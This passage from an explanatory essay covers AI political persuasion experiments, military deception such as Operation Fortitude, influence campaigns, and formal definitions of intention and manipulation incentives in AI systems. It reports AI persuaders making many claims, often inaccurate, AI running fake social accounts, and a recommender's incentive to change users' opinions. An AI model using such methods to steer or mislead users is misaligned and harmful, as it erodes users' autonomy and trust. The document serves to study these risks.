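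In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments that could measure small effects. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much various changes added to the shift in opinion.

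| Change | Extra shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |

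The personal data included the participant's initial opinion, a written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. No way of using this data added more than one point. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them presumably came from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

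The reward model is itself a model of the recipient. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, which is a clear case of steering. The gain in persuasion was smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice. The experiments show that predicting the recipient's response can make messages more persuasive, even though a personal profile added little to the prediction.

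The successful methods all increased the amount of information models gave. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. They also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Falsehood doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since instructing a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

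Earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders had produced conflicting results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies and found that the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82 percent of the variation between them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points compared with a neutral chat. The debaters shifted them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters improved to 9.7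 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write like a debater, with about 50 words per message and a minute and a half between messages. At full speed, it averaged 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 claims under the restriction. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in average effect. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

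Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would be harder to move than the participants in the 2025 experiments, because the prosecutor can change her belief in individual cases but not its average across cases. The models in those experiments moved average opinion by 9.4 points towards whichever side the researchers had assigned. Political opinions are not probabilities, and participants may have learned something true. But an ideal reasoner would know that a partisan had selected the facts and would discount them. Real recipients seem to discount too little, so the theory may understate how much a sender can achieve.

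### Why personal data added so little

One possible explanation is that messages need little tailoring. If nearly everyone finds a long list of facts convincing, the best message for one person is close to the best for another. The contest with the debaters fits this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographics, politics and psychology, and the AI beat human persuaders by a statistically significant margin in 45 of them. Its lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue and among those who initially disagreed more. But group averages can hide the differences between individuals that a personal profile is meant to reveal.

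The profiles also contained little information. Age, sex and party only weakly predict which argument will work on someone, and the prosecutor's table shows that a weak predictor can be useless even when it is better than chance. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, acknowledged a similar limitation in their earlier experiment, in which demographic tailoring by GPT-4 had no effect. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and said the result might be a lower bound on what such targeting can do.

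Mistaken tailoring can make messages less effective, which lowers the average effect of tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that charity appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in the second study but not in the first.

There is some evidence that better information helps. *Tailored Truths* cites work by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by a few demographic facts was 70 percent more effective than sending everyone the single best message. They had first tested the messages on a sample of people to see which worked on whom, rather than relying on a language model to guess what a person of a given age and party would like. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that richer psychological data, such as personality traits or moral values, may also be necessary. However,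 its survey of the evidence also shows how weak designs can mislead. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy, but the advantage seems to have disappeared in a fourth that included a group without personalisation.

Adapting the style of a message is different from adapting its content. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which matching a system's style to the user's personality made people think better of the system without making it more persuasive. But people may talk more often to a system they like, and that effect can't be measured in a single session.

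In the 2025 experiments, a model without a profile could still learn from the participant's messages. Someone who answers "but who will pay for it?" reveals more about what would change her mind than her age and party do. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of knowing a few facts in advance, on top of whatever the model learns during the conversation.

For these reasons, the small effect seems to come more from the limited data supplied than from a limit on recipient models. *Tailored to you* (2026) points out that assistants can now draw on memories of earlier sessions and on information that users enter about themselves. That is far more than the persuasion experiments provided. But more data won't help much if people respond alike. A good test would give one persuader months of a participant's own chats and another persuader a stranger's chats, and compare the results. The answers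 of simulated individuals correlate only weakly with those of the people they copy, which suggests that the gain from more data might be modest for now.

### What conversation adds

A conversation gives the sender a feedback loop. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. But a conversation also contains far more text, so the gain may come from the extra text rather than from the model's reacting to the participant.

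The slowed-down AI helps to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of information. It exchanged about as many messages with each person as the unrestricted AI did (6.4 turns against 6.5), so it had about as many chances to react, but it wrote only about 350 words in total, compared with about 1,900. Its effect was about 30 percent smaller, probably mostly because it gave less information. How much of the remaining 70 percent depends on feedback is unknown. Finding out would require comparing a conversation with a fixed text of the same length and with the same number of claims.

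The adversary in the two-squares game benefited more obviously from watching its player, because it needed to know where the player would look next. Persuading someone about a tax policy may need less precise timing than getting her to the umbrella stall before it closes.

### From opinions to actions

Steering the world usually requires people to do something, and the methods that best change opinions differ from those that best change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss one of eight real petitions with British adults for about seven minutes. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

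Across models and prompts, the effect on people's support for the petition had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and starting with small requests before larger ones added 20.6. A prompt that let the model freely combine all the strategies added 23.7. The range is narrow, so the choice of strategy affected signing much less than whether people talked to the AI at all.

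The judge's threshold suggests why a message can affect opinions and actions differently. A message can change a firm opponent's opinion a lot without persuading her to sign, while a supporter may need only a reminder. Consistent with this, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A sender who wants signatures should therefore look for supporters who haven't yet acted, and even a crude fact about each person could be very useful for finding them. The experiments on personalised arguments did not test this kind of targeting, which involves choosing who receives a message.

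Talking to an AI can also change how much people donate. In the last of the contests with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. Claude argued with facts about what a donation achieves, so information can prompt action if it is about the action. But the sums were small, and signing a petition takes little effort. All these participants were also paid to take part, whereas a company or campaign would first have to persuade people to spend ten minutes talking to its AI.

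The changes in opinion faded, but not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contests with human experts after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A sender who needs an opinion to last until an election next year would have to keep renewing it, which an assistant that people use every day could do. A sender who wants a single action, such as a donation, needs to succeed only once. The charity kept the money donated after the fundraising conversations, even though about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the professionals had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

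## Military deception and reflexive control

Military deceivers try to get a few people to make a specific decision, often with little more than words. The most famous success came in 1944, when a double agent in London helped persuade German commanders to keep an army away from the fighting in Normandy. Soviet theorists later developed a general theory of control through information. Both are standard examples of steering through a narrow channel, though how much the messages themselves achieved is less clear than the popular story suggests.

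### Lefebvre's theory

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematical psychologist, introduced the term *reflexive control* in the 1960s. In 1967 he defined it as a process in which one party transfers to another the grounds for making a decision (quoted in Klarić and Mandić, *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*). Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, describes the version that soldiers adopted. A sender gives an opponent specially prepared information, and the opponent reasons from it as he normally would and freely makes the decision the sender wanted.

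The sender therefore has to know how the opponent reasons. Russian officers use the term "filter" for the concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true reports from false ones. The sender studies the opponent's filter, finds its weakest point and sends something that will get through there.

Lefebvre also invented a notation for who knows what, which Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017) restate in *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems*. The real situation is $T$, and $Tx$ is X's picture of it. Y's picture of X's picture is $Txy$, so the last letter always names the person who holds the picture. If X becomes aware of the situation, and Y then becomes aware of both the situation and X's picture, the system grows like a product in algebra:

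$$T \;\to\; T(1+x) = T + Tx \;\to\; (T+Tx)(1+y) = T + Tx + Ty + Txy.$$

Thomas mentions a basketball feint as a classic case. The attacker, X, plans to go right, and this plan is part of $Tx$. She drops her left shoulder, so the defender Y's picture of her plan, $Txy$, becomes "she is going left", and he steps left. To choose this feint on purpose, she needs a picture of how he will read her, which is $Txyx$.

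A Russian colonel, S. Leonenko, ranked such reasoning by degree. A player who ignores the opponent has degree 0. A player who assumes that the opponent ignores him has degree 1, a player who allows for an opponent of degree 1 has degree 2, and so on. A defender of degree 1 assumes that the attacker will go where his shoulder points, so an attacker of degree 2 beats him by pointing his shoulder left and going right.

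Overestimating an opponent can do as much harm as underestimating him, so Thomas's claim that the side with the highest degree has the best chance of winning is only partly true. For example, an attacker of degree 4 may face a naive defender. She expects him to see through a feint to the left and step right, so she shows left and goes left, where he is waiting. An accurate model of this defender would help her more than a deeper one.

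Chotikul writes in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986) that Soviet experiments showed reflexive control can work without feedback, provided the sender imitates the opponent's reasoning accurately enough. This would matter for an AI that gives a single answer and never learns what happened. But Chotikul reports no results from these experiments. She also repeats Lefebvre's opinion that American society had a "rank of reflection" of zero and Soviet society a rank of one, with no measurement to support it.

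Most of the evidence for the theory is anecdotal. In October 1993, members of the Russian parliament were occupying their building against President Yeltsin's orders. According to Thomas, the police let protesters overrun a communications post, and the authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", meaning parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out and told the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them. Thomas heard this from a lieutenant in the ministry that ran the operation. Khasbulatov and Rutskoi may have had other reasons to send the crowd to the station.

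Some Russians also regard the American missile defence programme of the 1980s as reflexive control because, they say, it led the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. The theory of reflexive control is hard to test against history because it can explain any decision an enemy later regrets.

### How the British built a trusted channel

Britain deceived Germany through Germany's own spies. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) describes how new German spies in Britain had orders to contact spies already there, all of whom were working for MI5, the British security service. Of the 21 agents whom Germany sent in advance of its planned invasion of Britain, 20 surrendered or were captured, and one killed himself. A group called the Twenty Committee, from the Roman numeral XX or "double cross", decided what the turned agents could report. Germany also sent these agents questionnaires, which revealed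 what German intelligence already knew and what it wanted to find out.

The most successful agent, Juan Pujol, was a Spanish volunteer who hated Nazism. He got the Germans to recruit him, then used a guidebook to write them reports from Lisbon while pretending to be in England. One report described a nonexistent convoy from Liverpool to Malta. British codebreakers reading German messages encrypted with Enigma machines learned that German submarines were preparing to attack it. The decrypts, known as Ultra, showed that the Germans trusted Pujol before the British had agreed to employ him.

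The British brought Pujol to London in 1942 and gave him the codename GARBO. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. Some of the reports were true but useless. Just before the Allied landings in North Africa, an invented sub-agent on the Clyde reported a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings but arrived too late to help, and the Germans replied that Pujol's last reports were "magnificent". Tavares notes that when a report turned out to be false, Pujol could blame a sub-agent and disown him.

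### Operation Fortitude

In January 1944 the Germans asked Pujol to keep them informed about the coming invasion of Europe. The Allies had chosen to land in Normandy. *What's the context* (2014) quotes their deception plan, which aimed to make the enemy "dispose his forces in areas that would least interfere" with the real operations. As part of the plan, the Allies feigned threats to Norway (Fortitude North) and to the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest to England (Fortitude South). The planners wanted German divisions to stay in the Pas de Calais even after the real landings.

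The British first presented the Germans with a false threat, the First US Army Group, which supposedly had 11 extra divisions in south-east England under George Patton, one of the Allies' best-known tank commanders. MI5's agents reported it in snippets and let German analysts piece them together. Pujol's network and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages before the landings, and Madrid sent the reports on to Berlin. Other channels supported the story. English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* describes how signallers with real Canadian troops in Kent transmitted a mass of dummy traffic, some of it from tunnels under Dover Castle.

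On 6 June, the day of the landings, Pujol had an urgent warning ready for 3 a.m., too late for the Germans to use. The German operator missed the appointment, and Pujol complained bitterly about the negligence, which improved his reputation. In his most important message, sent early on 9 June, he pointed out that Patton's army had not moved and concluded that Normandy was a diversion before the main attack on the Pas de Calais. He also reported that 75 divisions had gathered in England, which implied that a large force had yet to land.

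Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* says that this report reached Hitler and that German units on the move then halted. According to MI5, the German commander in the west, Gerd von Rundstedt, rejected Erwin Rommel's proposal to send divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy. Two armoured and 19 infantry divisions stayed in the Pas de Calais through July and August.

The British could follow much of this by decrypting German messages. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, decrypts showed that Madrid had forwarded many of Pujol's messages to Berlin marked "urgent". The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reproduces a decrypted German message that passed his post-invasion report to the high command. According to Weapons and Warfare, on 24 July British intelligence could still see from the decrypts that the Germans feared a second landing, and saw no large transfer of forces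 from the Pas de Calais. Tavares calls the arrangement a closed loop, because the British could see which stories the Germans doubted and change them. Controllers of chaotic systems make repeated corrections in the same way.

### How much did the deception cause?

The decrypts showed what German commanders believed, but not what they would have believed without Pujol. MI5 itself says that Hitler had always thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely landing place. It offered the shortest crossing, and the Germans were about to launch flying bombs at London from that coast. If, for example, the divisions had a 70 percent chance of staying without the deception and a 90 percent chance with it, the deception's foreseeable influence was 20 percentage points, although popular accounts attribute the outcome entirely to it.

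Some historians who compared the deception with German decisions have been sceptical of its effect. Klaus-Jürgen Müller doubted that the threat to Norway changed anything, since Hitler had his own reasons for keeping a large garrison there. Craig Bickell argued in 2000 that Fortitude South had much less influence on German dispositions than its admirers believe. Ben Macintyre suggests in *Double Cross* (2012) that Alexis von Roenne, the intelligence officer who passed on greatly inflated estimates of Allied strength, may not have believed them. If so, the deception succeeded partly because he passed on figures he knew or suspected were false.

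The evidence for the message of 9 June is stronger. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, Rundstedt cited Pujol's reports in meetings with Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the German high command. When British questioners showed Keitel the message after the war, he was almost certain that it had caused the order to halt. But he was a prisoner judging in hindsight, and he had just been shown the explanation. Some of the halted armour also reached Normandy within weeks, and units of the 1st SS Panzer Division were fighting there by the end of June.

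Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the historian Terry Crowdy, who thinks the length of the message should have made the Germans suspicious, because a real spy could hardly have stayed on the air for so long. They did not ask about this, perhaps because they trusted Pujol so much, and perhaps also because he was telling them what they already thought.

The deception probably delayed some reinforcements when delay was very valuable. It is much less likely to have kept 21 divisions in place for two months by itself, since German commanders expected a landing there and Allied bombing had wrecked the railways and bridges the divisions would have needed to move.

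### Working rules

Deception planners learned to start from the action they wanted the enemy to take. Dudley Clarke, who ran British deception in the Middle East, drew this lesson from an early failure. In the winter of 1940–41 the British convinced Italian commanders that they were about to attack British Somaliland, hoping the Italians would reinforce it. Instead, the Italians withdrew, and some of their troops went to Eritrea, where the real attack was coming. The deception produced the belief the British intended but the opposite of the action they wanted. The petition experiments found a similar gap between changing people's opinions and getting them to sign.

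Another rule is to reinforce what the target already believes. *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2019) describes how the Allies learned from decrypts in 1944 that the Germans were worried about a landing near Bordeaux, and so leaked details of a plan for one. The usual statistical support comes from Barton Whaley's 1969 collection of twentieth-century battles, in which deceptions that reinforced an existing expectation usually achieved surprise. The rule is plausible, but this kind of evidence exaggerates its value. A commander who already expects an attack at Calais is likely to defend Calais whether or not anyone deceives him, so a deception that confirms his opinion will nearly always seem to work.

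Operation Starkey shows that trust and feedback are not enough. The British used Pujol and the other double agents to suggest that they would land near Boulogne in September 1943. According to MI5's files, the Germans took a lively interest in an armoured division that Pujol had portrayed as a first-line formation. But when the ships sailed towards France and turned back, German forces hardly reacted. Over the year, Germany moved many divisions out of France because it needed them in Italy and Russia. The British had much the same agents and codebreakers as they would have in 1944, but in 1943 they needed the Germans to ignore more pressing needs.

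### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a clearer example of failure. Jelmar de Kievit, writing in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, describes months of Russian messages that called President Zelensky a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet. Russia aimed to turn Ukrainians against their government and make them welcome Russian troops. Instead, civilians dug trenches and reported Russian movements, even in the largely Russian-speaking south, and the army had to turn volunteers away because it lacked weapons. Russian planners had expected so little resistance that riot police travelled with the front-line troops.

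Russia seems to have had information about Ukrainians but a poor model of them. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, reported just before the invasion that Russian intelligence had commissioned opinion surveys in Ukraine, which found little trust in politicians. But people who distrust their government may still fight an invader. Russia also could not easily test its prediction, because the invasion itself provided the first real measurement of how Ukrainians would respond.

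De Kievit thinks another part of the campaign worked. Russia presented its troop build-up as an exercise and sent warships to the Black Sea in full view of NATO, which drew attention to the Donbas in eastern Ukraine. When Russia invaded, Ukraine's best units were in the east, and Russian troops near Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one. But Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years and had good reason to keep strong units there anyway. As with Calais, the target already held the belief the deceiver wanted it to hold, so the result is weak evidence of how much the deception added.

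### Influence campaigns online

Online campaigns reach far more people than Pujol did, but usually affect each person less. Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election by surveying almost 1,500 Americans several times and linking their answers to the posts each person could have seen. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was heaviest among strong Republicans, most of whom already supported Donald Trump. In the last month before the election, the average user could have seen about 4 of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

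They studied one platform and could have missed a small effect, which might matter in a close election. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the Russian operators could see from likes and shares which posts attracted attention, but not which posts changed a vote. The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson has argued that Russia's theft of Democratic emails mattered more, because journalists reported on the material. Influence through journalists resembles Fortitude more closely, since it depended on the predictable decisions of a fairly small group.

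So far, the evidence that AI makes such campaigns cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more effective. Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and colleagues (2025) found that a Russian-backed news site published more articles on more subjects after it started using a language model to rewrite articles. Survey participants found the new articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In June 2025 OpenAI's investigators said that the influence operations they had caught generally had not gained more engagement by using AI. In February 2026 the company described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose notes mentioned hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused the user's request to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the posts that appeared anyway attracted little attention.

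Some operations have begun to use AI for more than writing. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial service had used its Claude model to run over 100 fake accounts for several political clients. Claude decided when each account should comment on, share, like or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real people, though nothing they posted went viral. This is a feedback loop, but it measures engagement instead of the political result the client wanted.

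In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The researchers had no proof of a campaign in the United States, but modelling individual legislators is much closer to Pujol's method than flooding a platform with posts.

### When a few messages are enough

A simple calculation shows why Pujol's reputation mattered so much. Suppose that an honest spy would report "Calais" 80 percent of the time if the main attack were coming there and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. A spy under enemy control would report "Calais" only if it were false. Let $c$ be the chance, in the Germans' view, that their spy is under enemy control. His report then multiplies the odds of an attack on Calais by

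$$\frac{0.8(1-c)}{0.2(1-c)+c}.$$

The table shows how much the report changes the confidence of a commander who starts out 35 percent sure of Calais and of one who starts out 10 percent sure.

| Chance that the spy is controlled | Belief after the report, starting at 35% | Belief after the report, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 31% |
| 5% | 63% | 26% |
| 20% | 49% | 16% |
| 50% | 26% | 7% |

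If commanders keep their divisions at Calais whenever they think an attack there is at least 50 percent likely, the report changes their decision only when they already half believe in the attack and have little doubt about the spy. If their suspicion of the spy exceeds 37.5 percent, the report backfires and reveals that the attack is not coming. The 315 letters therefore produced much of the effect that people attribute to one message.

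It also helped that a handful of men could decide where 21 divisions went, so the British did not need to convince a whole population. Those men had no honest spies in Britain to contradict Pujol. He was asking them to leave troops where they were for a few critical weeks, which is much easier than getting them to start something new.

An AI assistant meets some of these conditions without trying to. It can earn a user's trust through thousands of correct answers, and some of its users make decisions that affect many people. But most users can compare its answers with other sources, and unlike the British, it usually can't read their private messages to see whether they believed it. A single misleading answer would be most dangerous if it reached a powerful person who was close to changing course, trusted the assistant and had no time to check.

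Famous cases don't show how often such opportunities arise. Historians write many books about Fortitude and few about Starkey, and deceivers have good reason to describe their successes in detail. If 50 operations each have a 10 percent chance of a spectacular success, about five will succeed, and a reader who hears only of those five will think the method nearly always works. The record of online campaigns has the opposite bias, because companies report the operations they catch, which may be the clumsy ones. The British kept the Double Cross system largely secret until 1972, so a 1960s list of known deceptions would have left out the most successful one.

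## Definitions that separate intended effects from side effects

The Allied planners wrote down which German decisions they wanted, which shows that they were steering. An AI system usually leaves no such plan, and its account of why it did something may be wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to define intention by what a system would do in different circumstances. Roughly, a system intends an effect if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that effect been guaranteed anyway.

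### An adviser that earns points for sales

Suppose an AI adviser writes to people considering travel insurance and earns one point per sale. 60 percent of customers buy when the wording is urgent, compared with 40 percent when it is neutral. Urgent wording also worries more people. The adviser might intend the sales, the worry or both.

A *causal influence model* describes such a situation with three kinds of variable. The decision variable is what the system chooses, here the wording. Chance variables are events in the world, such as whether the customer worries and whether she buys. The utility variable is what the system tries to maximise, here its points. Arrows run from causes to effects. Every variable except the decision has a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and from random background factors, which researchers call the *setting*. Anyone with the model can override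 a rule, for instance by making the customer buy regardless of the message, and work out the effects.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, used closely related models to define intention. Let $a$ be the action that the agent chose, $a'$ an alternative and $U$ the utility. Then look for a set of variables $Y$ such that

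$$E[U \mid a] \;\le\; E[U \mid a',\ Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } a],$$

and such that no smaller part of $Y$ would do. The agent intends to affect everything in a set like this. In the example, urgent wording earns 0.6 points per customer. If neutral wording came with the same purchases, it would also earn 0.6, so the adviser intends to affect sales.

Whether the adviser intends the worry depends on why urgent wording sells. Suppose urgent wording worries 60 percent of customers and neutral wording worries 20 percent. In one version, worried customers buy 80 percent of the time and calm ones 30 percent, whatever the message. Urgent wording then sells to $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ of customers, and neutral wording to $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. If neutral wording were guaranteed to worry the same people as urgent wording, it would sell just as well, so the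 adviser intends the worry as a means to the sale. In another version, the two wordings sell at the same rates as before, but the difference arises because the urgent message mentions a deadline, and worry has no effect on sales. Neutral wording would still sell to only 40 percent of customers if it were guaranteed to cause the same worry, so the worry is a side effect. The adviser could foresee the worry equally well in both versions.

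The definition uses sets of effects because people often act for several reasons at once. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, donating is worth 7 overall. Keeping her money and still getting one benefit would be worth only 4, but keeping it and getting any two would be worth 8, which is better than donating. Each pair is therefore a minimal set, and every benefit belongs to at least one pair, so she intends all three. The charity also puts her on its mailing list, but she doesn't intend to receive the newsletter because no minimal set includes it.

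### Intending only what one can cause

Intending to affect something is different from intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added a second step, in which an agent intends the best result for itself among those it considers possible.

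Ward and colleagues found that this step can give the wrong answer. In their example, an app earns a reward when a user watches the videos it recommends. The best result for the app is that the user falls asleep with it running, but the app can't make anyone fall asleep. By the 2018 definition, the app intends only the "watching" that happens while the user is asleep, not the viewing it actually causes by recommending addictive videos.

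They repair this by guaranteeing an effect only in some settings, and looking for the smallest set of settings that would make the alternative just as good. Suppose that among 100 of the adviser's customers, 40 would buy after either message, 20 would buy only after the urgent one, and 40 would never buy. Guaranteeing the 20 extra sales is enough to make neutral wording as good as urgent wording. The adviser therefore intentionally causes those 20 sales, and merely benefits from the 40 that would happen either way.

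Ward and colleagues proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome by this definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, which can differ from reality. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

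The same reasoning covers effects that cancel in expectation. For example, a weather assistant might prefer that its user meet her future business partner, but expect the meeting to be equally likely whether it forecasts rain or stays silent. Silence is then already as good as the forecast, without guaranteeing any of the forecast's effects. The smallest set of effects that would need to be guaranteed is empty, so the assistant doesn't intend the meeting even if the forecast brings it about.

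### Reading incentives from a graph

Designers often know what causes what in a system's environment before they know any probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, showed how much they can learn from the arrows alone. They define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ by asking whether it would matter if the agent could use its decision to influence $X$ separately from everything else. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take under some decision $d$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

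$$E[U_{X_d}] \neq E[U],$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when only $X$ responds to $d$ and the rest of the world goes on as before.

A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. In the main example, a system chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect her clicks, so the system may have a reason to change her opinions, perhaps by showing posts that stir strong emotions and make her clicks easier to predict. If no arrow led from her opinions to her clicks, any change in her opinions would be a side effect. The user's original opinions also affect her clicks, but the system can't influence them, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

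Ward and colleagues proved that the same criterion applies to intention. An agent can intend an effect only if the effect lies on a path from its decision to its utility, and for any graph with such a path, some choice of probabilities makes the agent intend the effect. The graph therefore shows which effects an agent could intend, but whether it does intend them depends on the probabilities.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on an effect without intending that effect. Suppose urgent wording would sell to 70 percent of customers if it caused no more worry than neutral wording, but the extra worry puts some off, so it sells to only 60 percent. The adviser has an instrumental control incentive on worry because it would sell more if it could keep the urgent wording and reduce the worry. But it doesn't intend to worry anyone, because guaranteeing the same worry under neutral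 wording would only make neutral wording sell worse.

A graph can also leave out an important incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, to remove its incentive to change her opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people began to respond differently to the posts, the records would change, then the predictions, then the recommender's behaviour. The recommender would be adapting to how it influences people, although the original graph shows no such path. They concluded that designers can trust such a graph only if the rules for its chance and utility variables don't depend on one another.

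### Systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its behaviour affected the world differently, and they propose a series of experiments for applying this definition. Their simplest example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, then slides the way it chose 75 percent of the time and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 70 percent of the time if it chooses right ($0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$) and 30 percent of the time if it chooses left.

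An experimenter can now swap the two probabilities for the cheese, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the mouse can learn about either change, it will start going left. To test whether the mouse cares about its position in itself, she makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

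This method excludes things that produce a useful result by accident. A rock of the right size may block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat operates as before and keeps making the room colder, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

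Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Reinforcement learning adapts a system's behaviour to its effects, but the system may stop adapting once training ends and its parameters are fixed. An adviser that had learned to write urgently might keep doing so after customers came to distrust urgent messages. The adviser would be an agent only when considered together with its training. This distinction is less important for safety while customers react as they did during training, because the finished adviser then sends the same messages as one that works out their effects each time.

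### Testing GPT-4

An AI system's model of the world is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also gave a definition that relies only on behaviour. Under it, a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the system does. They proved that this agrees with their main definition if the system does as well as possible under every change to its environment and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

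The first example comes from earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One system trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right-hand end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another system trained on levels with coins in many places. When a coin was directly in front of it, it no longer headed for the end of the level, which suggests that it did intend to get the coin.

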